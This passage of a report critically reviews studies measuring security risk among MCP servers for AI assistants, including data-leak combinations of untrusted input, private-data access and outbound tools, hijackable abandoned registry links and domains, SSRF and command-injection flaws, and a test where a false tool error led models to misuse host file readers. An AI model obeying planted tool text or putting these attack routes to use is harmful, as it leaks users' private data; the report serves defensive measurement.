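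OX Security, another security software company, looked mainly at where servers run. Its researcher Moshe Siman Tov Bustan reported the results in *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), which The Hacker News labels as a partner contribution. OX started with 15,465 registry listings and reduced them to 5,095 distinct hostnames, the part of a web address that identifies a machine or service. The article says the listings came from five registries, but Infosecurity Magazine names only three.

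Of the hostnames, 15.6% led to machines outside the United States, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia. Another 0.45%, about 23, used consumer tunnelling services, which make a program on a personal computer reachable from the internet. These figures matter to a company with rules about where its data may go, but they don't show what the tools can do. A server in an approved country can have the leak combination just as easily.

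OX also found that 2.3% of the hostnames no longer led anywhere. Six belonged to expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. A buyer could then receive requests from assistants still configured to use the old server. This can leak data, but the attacker must control a server rather than just plant a post. The registries are public, so others can repeat the address lookups, though the results may change if operators move their servers. OX's article refers readers to a separate report for the full method and ends with an invitation to a company webinar.

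## Analyses of server source code

Most of the scans by security companies relied on what developers wrote about their own tools. Source code is better evidence because it determines what happens when an assistant calls a tool. A tool described as searching local files might also search the user's cloud storage, or upload every search term to an outside machine. The model has no way to detect this, since the host gives it the tool's name, description and input schema but not the code.

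Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare the descriptions and code of 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers. Because models tend to give the answer a question's wording suggests, the team asked about each tool twice, once looking for agreement and once looking for conflict, and used a further prompt when the answers differed. The model found a mismatch in 9.93% of the tools, or about 1,900. The most common problem was a description that listed more functionality than the code provided.

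A survey of descriptions will therefore count some capabilities that don't exist and miss some that do. But a 10% mismatch rate is probably too low to explain why more than 80% of the tools Zhao and colleagues flagged from descriptions failed their trials.

### Which functions the code calls

The simplest way to survey code is to list the system functions it uses. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, July 2025) did this for 2,562 servers from the directory MCP Market. The study's program downloaded each server's code, skipped third-party libraries, and compared the remaining function calls with a list of security-relevant calls in four classes.

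| Resource class | What the calls do | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Open connections, send web requests, look up addresses | 1,438 | 56.1% |
| System | Start other programs, run commands, change settings | 1,237 | 48.3% |
| File | Read, write or list files | 613 | 23.9% |
| Memory | Inspect memory or share it between programs | 25 | 1.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a server can use several classes.

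None of these classes matches a capability needed for a leak. In the network class, for example, a tool that downloads a web page and returns its text has an ingestion capability, while a tool that posts a message to a public channel has an outbound capability. A tool that posts a comment and returns the replies has both. A tool that requests today's exchange rate from a bank's service has neither, because no stranger can write the response and the request contains only the name of a currency. A mail tool that reads the user's inbox over the network has a private-data capability, even if it never opens a local file.

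All of these tools may call the same function, but the counts don't record where the address comes from, what the request contains or what the tool returns, which is how the tools differ. The file class is also a poor measure of access to private data, since it includes a chart maker that only saves images and leaves out the mail tool.

Li and colleagues also conclude that less popular servers carry out riskier operations. They base this on 1,837 "API calls" in servers with ten or fewer GitHub stars, far more than in any group with more stars. But the totals for all groups add up to exactly 2,562, the number of servers, so the 1,837 are almost certainly servers rather than calls. The figure therefore shows only that most servers have few stars.

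Dividing by the size of each group gives nearly the opposite result. File calls appear in 20% of servers with at most ten stars, 24% of those with 11 to 100, 52% of those with 101 to 1,000, and 62% of those with 1,001 to 10,000. The share with system calls rises from 45% to 91% over the same range, while the share with network calls has no steady trend. Popular projects probably contain more code, and so more calls of every kind. Still, a survey that counts all servers equally may understate the share of commonly used servers that can read files or run commands.

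The results of such searches also depend on the programming language. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) built mcp-sec-audit, a toolkit that looks for keywords linked to commands, files and network access, and tested it on nine servers that other developers had made vulnerable on purpose. The keyword search flagged both Python servers but missed all seven JavaScript servers, because it cannot yet analyse JavaScript. One of the missed servers was built to run an attacker's code and received a score of zero.

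The toolkit can also run a server in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and record what the server does. This analysis flagged all nine servers. Five of the seven JavaScript servers received the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although one demonstrated outdated packages and another a misleading name. The sandbox may have detected something these programs share, such as how they start, rather than what their tools can do. The test included no harmless servers, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

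### Following data through a server

Taint analysis traces data through a program from a source to a sensitive operation, called a sink. The analyst chooses a source, such as the arguments a tool receives, and marks its data as tainted. An analyzer then follows that data through the code, marking every variable that receives it and any longer text built from it as tainted too. If tainted data reaches a sink, the analyzer reports the path, unless a check along the way has made the data harmless.

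In a tool that fetches web pages, for example, the model supplies an address, the code checks its format, and a function sends a request to that address. The address is the source and the function is the sink. If the checks are too weak, an attacker who can influence the model may be able to make the tool contact a machine on the user's internal network. Security researchers call this flaw server-side request forgery (SSRF).

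Data also travels back through the same tool. The website returns a page, the code may shorten it, and the tool passes the text to the host. On this path, the source is the downloaded text and the sink is the tool's result.

Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026) use a similar tool as the running example in *Unsafe by Flow*. They call the path from the model's arguments to a sensitive operation request-side propagation, and the path from outside content to the tool's result return-side propagation. Their program, MCP-BiFlow, looks for both paths. They assume much the same about the attacker as Zhao and colleagues do, except that the attacker can also supply input directly.

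MCP-BiFlow first has to find the code behind each tool. Some developers declare a tool next to the function that runs it. Others list their tools in one place and send every call through a general handler, which picks the function by name. Hou and colleagues manually checked 100 Python projects and 100 JavaScript or TypeScript projects, and found the direct style in only 54 of the first group and 30 of the second. MCP-BiFlow recognises ten ways of publishing a tool and 16 ways of routing a call. It then starts tracing at the function that runs for each tool, so that data from one tool isn't mixed into the analysis of another.

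The tracing works from both ends. Let F(S) be all the code that data from a source S can reach, and B(K) all the code that can contribute to what arrives at a sink K. A candidate path must lie in the overlap of the two:

F(S) ∩ B(K).

For a request-side path, S is the set of arguments the model supplies and K is an operation such as running a command. For a return-side path, S is content from outside the program and K is the tool's result. Fixed rules discard paths with an effective safeguard, such as a short list of allowed addresses. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex judges the unclear cases.

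To test MCP-BiFlow, the team collected 32 publicly documented vulnerabilities in MCP servers. The program found 30 (93.8%). MCPScan, another scanner made for MCP, found 11. Among general code analysers, Snyk Code found 10, Semgrep 8 and CodeQL 1. Most of the general analysers' misses are unsurprising, because they often cannot identify where an MCP tool begins. Every case in the test was a real vulnerability, so the result measures recall but not precision. The paper is inconsistent about which two cases MCP-BiFlow missed. The text includes the web fetcher from the running example, but the results table lists it as found.

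The make-up of the test set matters more for the leak pattern than this inconsistency does. Of the 32 cases, 24 are request-side only and eight are mixed chains, in which content passes through a tool's result and later contributes to a harmful operation. None is return-side only, so the 93.8% is weak evidence of how well MCP-BiFlow finds tools that only bring in outside text.

### From 15,452 repositories to 87 servers

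Hou and colleagues then gathered 75,380 repository links from three directories. After removing duplicates and projects that did not look like working servers, they had 15,452 repositories in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Of these, 48% were in JavaScript or TypeScript, so a Python-only analyser would have missed them.

| Stage | Findings | Servers | Share of repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysed by MCP-BiFlow | – | 15,452 | 100% |
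| Candidates, with near-duplicates merged | 549 clusters | 424 | 2.7% |
| Confirmed by manual review | 118 paths | 87 | 0.56% |

In a first review, the team judged 278 of the 549 clusters reportable and 55 unclear, and rejected 216. The main reason, in 122 cases, was that the user's input did not actually control where a request went. A stricter review to decide what to disclose to developers left 118 paths. The team set a high bar for disclosure and may have dropped some real flaws, so the 21% that remained does not directly measure precision.

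The paper has no separate total for return-side paths. It sorts the 118 confirmed paths by their final operation: 111 run code, five run database queries and two send web requests. It doesn't list any path whose only effect is to pass outside text to the model.

Such paths must be more common than Hou and colleagues found. Zhao and colleagues confirmed an ingestion tool on 9.4% of their servers. The same share of Hou and colleagues' 15,452 servers would be about 1,450, more than three times the 424 that had any candidate. Hou and colleagues probably found fewer because they reviewed only the highest-risk results, and a tool that only returns a web page would rank low.

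Their example of return-side risk also ends in code execution. The server search-solodit-mcp retrieves published security reports from the website Solodit. It passed the downloaded data to eval, a function that runs text as code, so anyone who controlled the data could have run code on the user's machine. A developer could fix this by using an ordinary parser. The repaired tool would still return text from an outside website to the model, which is enough to give it an ingestion capability.

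### Flaws and normal capabilities

A code flaw lets someone make a tool do something its developer did not intend, whereas a capability is something the tool does on purpose. All three servers in the leak described at the start of the report work as designed, so a correct audit of their code could find no bugs. Even a thorough analysis that counts bugs therefore misses most of the leak pattern.

Some researchers exclude normal capabilities. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) searched 39,884 repositories for three kinds of flaw: SSRF, the injection of system commands, and access to files outside an intended folder. It confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws by getting an AI agent to trigger each one, and 67 of these have received identifiers in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. At most 0.27% of the repositories therefore contain one of the confirmed flaws. The study doesn't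 count a tool as vulnerable if its purpose is to run arbitrary commands, because users expect it to do so. This rule would exclude execute-command, which Zhao and colleagues give as an example of one tool that can carry out a whole leak.

Flaws still matter to the leak pattern because they can give a server capabilities that its description doesn't mention. For example, mcp-server-text-editor, one of the servers Hou and colleagues examined, lets an assistant view and edit files. When the assistant asked to view a folder, the server put the folder's path into a system command after checking only that the path was complete, so an attacker could run any command by supplying a specially written path. A surveyor relying on the description would record a private-data capability, but the flaw would also let an attacker use the server to download instructions or upload files.

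The 87 servers with a confirmed path make up 0.56% of the repositories. If each could do everything execute-command can, that share would have all three capabilities through known flaws, compared with the 0.15% of servers in the census that had them by design. This comparison is rough, and flaws that MCP-BiFlow missed or the reviewers set aside could raise the 0.56% figure.

Taint analysis could in principle count capabilities as well as flaws. A path from a web page to a tool's result counts as ingestion, a path from a private file to the result counts as private-data access, and a path from the model's arguments to a message or web request counts as outbound if an attacker can receive that message or request. MCP-BiFlow already traces much of this, but it groups web pages, local files and system logs into one class of outside content, so even a complete count of its paths into tool results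 would mix ingestion with private-data access.

*MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) uses a definition closer to the leak pattern. Its sinks are the parts of a tool's output likely to return to the model's prompt, and it does not assume that the tool is malicious. It can match a file's contents with the tool's output, which is direct evidence that the tool accessed private data. For network activity, it records signs that a tool tried to connect but doesn't fully trace the data, so it is less suited to detecting planted text that arrives through web pages.

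### File access beyond a tool's purpose

Reading a file may be a tool's normal job or a flaw, depending on which file it is. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, try to draw that line for each tool. They define Reach(t) as everything on the file system that a tool t can read or write when an attacker influences its arguments. B(t) is the access that the tool's description and setup justify. A tool has the flaw they are looking for when

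Reach(t) ⊄ B(t),

which means that at least some of what it can reach lies outside what it should. If a user installs a general file reader and gives it the whole disk, the tool cannot have this flaw, although it could still hand over every access key on the machine.

The team began with 21,097 listings from nine registries. Many were remote services, had no available code or failed to start. Static analysis produced results for 4,292 servers and flagged 2,818 of them (65.7%) for a total of 10,304 possible problems, mostly missing or weak checks on file paths.

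To confirm a candidate, the researchers placed a fake credential outside the folders the tool should need and made three attempts:

1. The attack, without any restrictions, had to make the tool return the credential.
2. An ordinary request had to work while the operating system limited the tool to its permitted folders.
3. The same attack had to fail under those limits.

There were 150 confirmed instances, each a combination of a tool and a set of permitted folders. The evidence was the fake credential itself in 136 of them and something else, such as a changed file, in the other 14.

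The paper doesn't report how many servers contain the 150 confirmed instances, so the share of flagged servers with a confirmed flaw cannot be calculated. If each instance is on a different server, the confirmed flaws affect 5.3% of the flagged servers and 3.5% of those analysed, which are the highest possible shares. The total number of servers with the flaw could be higher, since the researchers tested only selected candidates. Some of the 150 instances may be legitimate access, because a language model helped to draft the permitted folders and nobody has measured how accurate those drafts are.

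A returned credential is strong evidence of the private-data access needed for a leak, and better evidence than a label based on a description. It doesn't show that a leak would happen, because the researchers called the tools directly and assumed that an attacker could get the model to make the same calls.

Anthropic's own Git server had one of these flaws, which Anthropic has since fixed. Git records versions of a project's files, and the server's git_add tool selects files for the next version. The tool accepted paths outside the project folder, so an attacker who could influence the path could make it select the user's private login key. A second tool, meant for reviewing changes, would then show the key's contents to the assistant.

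The study also shows that server categories are an unreliable guide to file access. Of 4,806 servers that the team managed to start and classify, 2,131 (44.3%) had at least one file-related feature, such as reading a file or accepting a file path. But 787 of those (37%) had no file-system label, so a survey that relied on the label would have missed them. Many of the 787 have good reasons to handle files. For example, a server that remembers past conversations has to save them. These figures come from a model's classification of the tools' descriptions and cover writing files as well as reading them, so they are not a count of servers with access to private data.

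### From flagged to confirmed flaws

The reported share of servers with a flaw depends heavily on whether anyone checked the findings. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) ran several static analysers, which examine code without running it, on 222 Python repositories and found at least one recognised type of weakness in 191 of them (86.0%). That count includes weaknesses that an attacker may have no way to use.

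| Study | Repositories or servers analysed | With at least one candidate | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 | 191 (86.0%) | Static findings only |
| Huang, Tang and colleagues | 4,292 | 2,818 (65.7%) | 150 instances, in at most 3.5% of servers |
| Hou and colleagues | 15,452 | 424 (2.7%) | 118 paths, in 0.56% of servers |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 | Not given | 106 flaws, in at most 0.27% of repositories |

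The teams looked for different flaws, so the rows don't measure the same rate. But in each study with both figures, the confirmed share is a small fraction of the flagged share.

Trend Micro, a security company, gives the most detailed account of how many reported vulnerabilities are rejected on review. Its researchers Oliveira and Fiser had an AI agent based on Google's Gemini examine 19,077 repositories, and it reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second pass with the same model removed obvious mistakes and left just over 15,000. An agent based on a different model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, then reviewed a random sample of 2,287 of these and kept 438. The researchers checked those by hand and judged 93 exploitable, or 4.1% of the sample.

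Of the 438 findings, 56.4% failed because the agent had ignored the context. In some cases, it reported that an attacker could insert a command to change data into a database query, although the server already let its users change that data. The agent had mistaken a capability for a flaw, so it was right to exclude the finding from a count of flaws. A survey of the leak pattern, however, would have to keep a similar finding if the server let an assistant read private records.

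Oliveira and Fiser estimate that 600 to 1,650 of the repositories contain exploitable vulnerabilities, most likely about 770. They get 770 by applying the 4.1% to 19,000 repositories. But 4.1% is a share of reported vulnerabilities, and a repository can have several of those or none. Applying it to the roughly 15,000 vulnerabilities left after the second pass gives about 610, which could affect at most 3.2% of the repositories. The true number could be higher, because nobody checked the 1,849 findings that the last agent rejected. If that agent missed 40% of the real vulnerabilities, which is the researchers' pessimistic assumption, the total would be about 1,020, in at most 5.3% of the repositories.

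Among the 93 confirmed vulnerabilities, the most common types were database command injection (26%), remote code execution (22.5%) and access to files outside the intended folder (19%). All three can expose private data, and code execution can also give an attacker a way to send it out. The sweep did not check which servers can read private data or send messages by design, so its 4.1% figure does not measure how common those servers are.

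## Registry crawls, live probes and tests of the scanners

Nobody has a complete list of MCP servers, so every percentage depends on the list used as its denominator. *A Large-Scale Evolvable Dataset for Model Context Protocol Ecosystem and Security Analysis* (Lin, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) described a collection of about 14,000 servers at the end of June 2025. Around the same time, Li and Gao (2025) collected 67,057 entries from six registries for *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*.

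Most of the difference probably comes from counting listings instead of distinct servers. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MCPZoo*, gathered 129,059 listings from eight directories and found 56,053 distinct servers behind them, or 2.3 listings per server. They tidied up the web addresses, then compared text from the code and configuration files and kept one server from each group of near-copies, so a lightly edited copy of another developer's project doesn't count as a separate server even though it has its own address.

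Wu and colleagues then tried to run the remaining servers. An AI agent wrote the build instructions for each server, read the error messages when a build failed and tried again. A server passed if it started and returned its list of tools. By 25 December 2025, 16,356 had passed, or 29% of the distinct servers. The same group repeated the exercise with a more capable system of several agents. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) reported more than 37,288 running servers out of 64,611, or 58%. Developers' code is unlikely to have become twice as reliable in seven months, so the number of runnable servers depends partly on how hard the surveyor tries to run them.

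The official registry is much smaller than most of these collections. Kraishan (2026) downloaded all of it in August 2026 for *Same Name, Different Server* and found 21,643 servers.

| Source | Date of data | Entries collected | Distinct servers | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | June 2025 | about 14,000 | – | – |
| Li and Gao | June–July 2025 | 67,057 | – | – |
| Wu and colleagues | December 2025 | 129,059 | 56,053 | 16,356 |
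| Chen and colleagues | July 2026 | 113,927 | 64,611 | over 37,288 |
| Kraishan | August 2026 | – | 21,643 | – |

Between December and July, the number of entries fell while the number of distinct servers rose. Either the directories removed many listings or the team changed how it collected them, so the entry totals are a poor measure of growth.

### How the list changes the percentage

Duplicates distort a percentage when servers with many listings differ from the rest. Suppose that 20 of 100 servers can read private data. If each of those 20 appears in four directories and each of the other 80 in two, then 80 of the 240 listings have the capability, which is 33% instead of 20%. Popular servers probably do appear in more directories, and in the source code survey by Li, Li and colleagues, popular projects made file calls more often. Duplicates may therefore inflate the figure for private-data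 access.

Dead entries lower the measured share if they stay in the total, because a server that no longer exists is counted as lacking the capability. Li and Gao found 833 vulnerable servers, or 1.2% of their 67,057 entries. But they looked for vulnerabilities only in the four registries that link to code kept elsewhere, and their program could extract tools for only 31,058 of the entries in those registries. The 833 servers are 2.7% of that smaller total.

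Servers whose code can't be fetched are harder to account for, because they could raise or lower the figure. Kraishan could fetch code for 14,353 of the 21,643 servers in the official registry and found a high-severity problem in 1,599 (11.1%) of those. The share for the whole registry would be 7.4% if none of the other 7,290 servers has such a problem, and 41% if all of them do. Neither extreme is plausible, but the fetched code can't narrow the range.

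There is no total from which to calculate such a range for servers that companies keep private. These servers often connect an assistant to internal mail, documents or customer records, so leaving them out probably removes many with access to private data. Surveys that run servers also miss some of the public ones. Zhao and colleagues kept only servers packaged for npx or uvx. *LiveMCPBench* (2025), a test of how well AI agents use MCP tools, began with 5,588 server configurations, removed those that needed a key, and ended with 70 servers after further selection. Removing servers that need a key makes sense for a benchmark that anyone can run, but the remaining servers can't serve as a sample of what people connect to their accounts.

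### Dead links and abandoned names

Li and Gao's crawl included 52,539 entries from four registries that store only a description and a link: mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP. Over 99% of the links led to GitHub. Of all the links, 1,379 (2.6%) were dead, ranging from 0.14% on Pulse MCP to 6.75% on mcp.so. MCP Store had few dead links, but 4.25% of its entries led to empty repositories.

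Attackers could take over some of these links. GitHub lets anyone register the name of a deleted account after 90 days, so an attacker could take the name, recreate the missing project and receive users who follow the link from the registry. Li and Gao found 212 dead links whose account no longer existed, although some of those accounts may still have been within the 90 days. Another 304 links worked only because GitHub forwards visitors from a developer's old account name to the new one. If an attacker registers the old name and recreates the project, the forwarding stops and visitors get the attacker's version. These 516 entries are about 1% of the 52,539.

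A hijacked server is a different threat from the leak pattern, in which every server works as its author intended. It is also more convenient for the attacker, who can write the text the server's tools return and see everything the assistant passes to them. Even a hijacked calculator could therefore bring in instructions and carry data out, so the attacker would need only a source of private data.

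The 833 vulnerable servers had ordinary code flaws, such as a tool that passes the model's input straight to a function that runs code. Li and Gao checked 41 of the 377 flagged servers from mcp.so by hand and rejected four, a precision of 90%. Because the sample was small, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 96%. The scanner flagged 4.4% of servers on mcp.so but 1.2% on MCP Store, so the choice of directory can change a result almost fourfold even with the same scanner. Li and Gao suggest that MCP Store may vet its servers better, but they have no direct evidence of its vetting, and the two directories may just list different kinds of server.

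A count of servers can miss private-data access, because a host's built-in tools can provide it before the user installs any server that reads files. Li and Gao built a tool that returned a false error message asking for more information, and connected it to four hosts (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline). They tested ten pairings of host and model, with five runs each. In every pairing, the message led the model to misuse one of the host's built-in tools, such as its file reader, in at least four of the five runs. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer ones may be less susceptible. Li and Gao do not count how many tools have an ingestion, private-data or outbound capability.

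### Servers that answer on the internet

A registry entry may describe a program that nobody is running. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) looked instead for servers live on the public internet. Padilla's program gathered candidate addresses from 11 sources, including registries, code-hosting sites and internet-scanning services. It then sent each address the opening message of an MCP session and counted the address as a server if the reply was valid.

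| Run in July 2026 | Candidate addresses | Confirmed servers | Rated critical | Critical share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July | – | 72 | – | – |
| 18 July | 3,485 | 140 | 17 | 12.1% |
| 21 July | 3,948 | 464 | 41 | 8.8% |
| 24 July | 4,110 | 296 | 35 | 11.8% |

The four runs found 640 different servers, which is 3% or 5% of the total found by Censys, a company that scans the internet, depending on which reported count is used. Padilla cites about 21,000 results from a May 2026 Censys search. Adversa AI's *Top MCP security resources* (2026), a digest published in early June, gives Censys's count as 12,520. The two figures may come from different searches.

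Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were missing from the scan three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers put servers online quickly and without security review. The rapid turnover seems real, but some of the missing servers may have been only temporarily unreachable. Padilla's explanations include restarts on shared hosting platforms and laptops that lose their connection, and the scanner skipped any address that took more than ten seconds to connect.

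The scan also seems to have been unstable. Between the second and third runs, the number of confirmed servers more than tripled, while the number of candidates rose by 13%. The first two runs found at most 212 different servers, and Padilla's totals imply that 151 of these, or at least 71%, did not appear in the last two runs, even though those runs found far more servers overall.

This turnover affects any percentage based on live servers. The number of servers rated critical fell from 41 to 35 between the last two runs, but their share rose from 8.8% to 11.8% because other servers disappeared faster. Pooling the runs gives short-lived experiments more weight than they would have on any single day, because a server that was online for one afternoon counts as much among the 640 as one that has run for a year.

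Entries in the official registry also change. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one, and found that 51% had changed their description, packages or web address. For 40.6% of the 8,900, the change was "silent", meaning the server kept its identifiers. Any edit to a description counts as silent, so many of these changes may be harmless rewording. More seriously, the entries for 370 servers (4.2%) came to point to a different host machine. Most had probably just moved, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a move from a takeover.

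None of the registry's 72,606 version records lists a server's tools. If a developer adds an email-sending tool to a server that previously only read files, the registry data won't show the change. Anyone keeping a capability census up to date therefore has to read the code or connect to the servers again.

### What the live audit tested

Padilla ran a full set of security tests on 414 of the 640 servers and reported 68 vulnerabilities after checking each by hand. If each was on a different server, they affect 16% of the servers tested. The automated results are less certain, because Padilla has not yet measured the precision or recall of each test.

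The most prominent result is that 91.8% of the audited servers did not use OAuth, a standard way to grant a program limited access to an account. Padilla treats these servers as unauthenticated, but a server without OAuth may still require a key or a fixed token. In the only run that recorded whether servers required credentials, 106 of 464 (23%) let anyone call their tools without them. Padilla also says that the tests covered only servers with no authentication requirement. If so, few of them would be expected to use OAuth.

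Padilla counted 687 tools that can run shell commands across the 640 servers, identifying them from their names, descriptions and parameters without running real commands through them. This is the audit's closest figure to a capability count, since a server with such a tool may have the whole leak combination. But Padilla doesn't say how many servers offer these tools, and one server with many of them would greatly increase the total. The audit concerned an attacker who connects to the server directly. Padilla excluded attacks that plant text for an assistant to read, along with all servers that run on users' own computers.

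Fixing a security flaw can also change a tool's capabilities. The document-processing server epwforge had a tool, fetch_url, that would request any web address. Padilla reported that an outsider could use it to reach the cloud provider's internal credential service. The fix limited the tool to a list of approved sites, so it now has an ingestion capability only if a stranger can post content on one of those sites.

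### Correcting a percentage for scanner error

Kraishan's study of the official registry is the only one here that adjusts its results for the scanner's measured errors. The scanner searched the code of 14,353 servers for 31 text patterns covering eight classes of problem. It found at least one problem in 2,183 servers (15.21%) and at least one high-severity problem in 1,599 (11.14%). Kraishan then checked 294 findings by hand, 42 from each of the seven classes in which the scanner had found anything.

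Overall precision was 0.56, but it varied widely by type of finding. Of the 42 findings about software dependencies not fixed to a specific version, 39 were correct, compared with only seven of the 42 about command injection. Pattern matching can detect a missing version number, but it can't easily establish whether an attacker's input will reach a command.

To correct a percentage, suppose that a scanner examines N servers and flags F of them, and that T servers really have the problem. Precision is the share of F that is correct, and recall is the share of T that the scanner flags. The number of correctly flagged servers is therefore F × precision, and it is also T × recall. Setting the two equal and dividing by N gives

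true prevalence ≈ observed prevalence × precision ÷ recall.

Kraishan's main example is unauthenticated exposure, which covers servers that accept connections from any machine, switch off authentication or accept requests from any website. The scanner flagged 1,373 servers, or 9.57%. Of the 42 findings Kraishan checked, 30 were correct, a precision of 0.71. Multiplying 9.57% by 30/42 gives a corrected rate of 6.83%, with a range of 5.4% to 7.9% from the uncertainty in both numbers.

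The same calculation reduces the estimated share of servers with command injection from 1.06% to 0.18%, and the share that forward users' access tokens from 0.68% to 0.54%. Few servers have more than one kind of problem, so Kraishan adds the three corrected shares to estimate that about 7.6% of servers have high-severity problems, down from the scanner's 11.14%.

Kraishan's calculation leaves out recall, which amounts to assuming that the scanner missed nothing. Correcting for missed servers means dividing 6.83% by recall, which can't exceed 1, so 6.83% is a lower bound, provided the precision is right. The true share would be 8.5% if recall were 0.8, and 13.7% if it were 0.5. If recall happened to equal precision, the false positives and missed servers would cancel out, and the original 9.57% would be correct.

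Kraishan checked for missed problems by reading 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing, and two contained a real problem. Kraishan describes this 1.7% miss rate as small. It is small for a single file, but the scanner read 248,817 files and produced only 4,719 findings, so at least 244,000 files had none. If the 120 were typical, the scanner missed a problem in about 4,100 of those files. At its overall precision of 0.56, only about 2,600 of its findings were real, which would put its recall near 40%.

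Two cases are too few for a firm estimate, and the same calculation gives a range for recall of about 15% to 70%. Both missed problems involved forwarded access tokens, so they can't be used to correct the figure for unauthenticated exposure, but they do make it risky to treat 7.6% as a best estimate. Kraishan says recall for the whole registry cannot be determined and calls the corrected values lower bounds, which is the safer interpretation.

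### When scanners disagree

Chen and colleagues report that existing scanners flag 96.89% of servers as risky, the highest figure in any of these studies, but they don't endorse it. When they checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct, and different scanners gave inconsistent results. A warning that applies to nearly every server also does little to help someone choose between them.

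Chen and colleagues measured precision per alert, and a server can have several alerts, so the true share of servers can't be found by halving the 96.89%. If every server got five alerts, each with an independent 45% chance of being correct, 95% of servers would have at least one real problem, even though most alerts would be false. The share would be lower if the false alerts were concentrated on the same servers. Correcting the percentage would require checking whole servers.

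A scanner can also miss nearly all the malicious servers in a test. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested two scanners on 120 generated malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. One of the scanners, mcp-scan from Invariant Labs, is meant to detect both toxic flows and malicious descriptions, but it detected only four of the servers, a recall of 3.3%. The servers were artificial, and many of the attacks may leave no trace in the material that mcp-scan examines, but a clean result from such a scanner is still weak evidence that a server is safe.

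Security scanners also disagree outside MCP. *After the Party* (2026) examined scans of skills, which are add-ons for the AI agent OpenClaw. Three scanners had all rated 61,990 listings, and on 23,702 of them (38%) at least one scanner raised a flag while another did not. The scanner with the best recall found only 61% of the cases that the researchers' own reference labels marked as problems.

Letter grades also depend on where the publisher sets the cut-offs between them. PointGuard AI gave a D or an F to 67% of the servers it graded, while Schipper's scanner put 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. The two results give opposite impressions, but they can both be accurate because each publisher decides which problems count, how much weight each one gets and where the bands begin.

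The share of servers that get a poor grade from the scanner maker SpiderRating depends heavily on the cut-off. SpiderRating's *We Scanned 5,928 MCP Servers, Then Manually Audited the Worst Ones* reports that 22% of servers have a D or an F and 74% have a C, which requires at least 5 points out of 10. The average score is 4.81, only 0.2 points above what it would be if every server had the lowest score its grade allows, so most of the C servers must score only just above 5. If a C required 5.5 points, more than half of all servers would have a D or an F.

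### Correcting a count of capabilities

Only Padilla's count of command tools comes close to measuring the three capabilities, and it doesn't separate them. Kraishan's class for tools that request web addresses without checking them covers 1.3% of servers. A news reader with a fixed source would not be in that class but could still bring in a stranger's text. Kraishan's other classes are faults rather than capabilities, as are the problems Li and Gao found in registries and code. Chen and colleagues measured how reliable the scanners' warnings are. The grades from PointGuard, Schipper and SpiderRating don't isolate the capabilities either.

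The same correction works for counts of capabilities. Zhao and colleagues confirmed 8.7% of tools. That share is already corrected for precision, because it excludes tools that failed a trial, but not for recall. If their method found 80% of the tools that have a capability, the true share is 10.9%.

A moderate error rate matters more for the leak combination, because a server counts only if the method finds all three capabilities. Suppose it finds each one 70% of the time. If the misses are independent, it finds all three on only 34% of the servers that have them. The census found two such servers, so the true count would be about six, or 0.4% of the 1,360. If the misses occur together, as when a missing token stops every tool on a mail server, the method finds all three on 70% of the servers that have them, and the true count would be about three.

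False labels compound in the same way. If each label is correct 71% of the time and the errors are independent, a server flagged for all three capabilities has all three only 36% of the time. A survey based on descriptions, without trials, could therefore report nearly three times as many self-sufficient servers as it correctly identified, even though 71% precision per label is far better than the 18.7% in the census.

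## Calculations of risk when several servers are combined

Even a scanner that labelled every server correctly would not show how many users an attacker could reach, because the combination of capabilities needed for a leak usually comes from connecting several servers that are harmless on their own. Zhao and colleagues point out that the attacker doesn't need to know in advance which servers the user has.

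The census lists 121 servers with only an ingestion capability, 149 with only private-data access and 89 with only an outbound capability. One server from each group is enough to provide all three capabilities needed for a leak, and there are 121 × 149 × 89, or about 1.6 million, such trios. They make up only 0.4% of all possible trios of the 1,360 servers, so their number doesn't show that a typical user has one. Invariant Labs' *Toxic Flow Analysis* explains that a set of servers is hard to test before use because the model may use any combination of the available tools.

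### Pynt's curve

Pynt (2025) estimates that the chance of a setup being high-risk rises from 9% with one server to 92% with ten. A high-risk setup has both an untrusted input and a sensitive capability, though the two can come from different servers.

According to *MCP Poses Security Risks*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, Yosef did not disclose the formula behind the estimates. Pynt advertises a webinar on "the math behind compositional risk", so it may have explained the formula there.

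The shares that Pynt did publish are enough to work out what random choice would produce. With 13% of setups taking untrusted input, 72% having a sensitive capability and 9% having both, 24% have neither. A set of k servers is not high-risk if none of them takes untrusted input (a chance of 0.87^k) or none has a sensitive capability (0.28^k). Sets with neither trait fall into both groups, so the calculation has to add them back once:

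high-risk share = 1 − 0.87^k − 0.28^k + 0.24^k.

For three servers, this is 1 − 0.659 − 0.022 + 0.014 = 0.333, or 33%. The second column of the table comes from Pynt, and the other two are calculations for comparison.

| Servers | Pynt's estimate | Random choice with Pynt's shares | 1 − 0.78^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 22% |
| 2 | 36% | 22% | 39% |
| 3 | 52% | 33% | 53% |
| 5 | 71% | 50% | 71% |
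| 10 | 92% | 75% | 92% |

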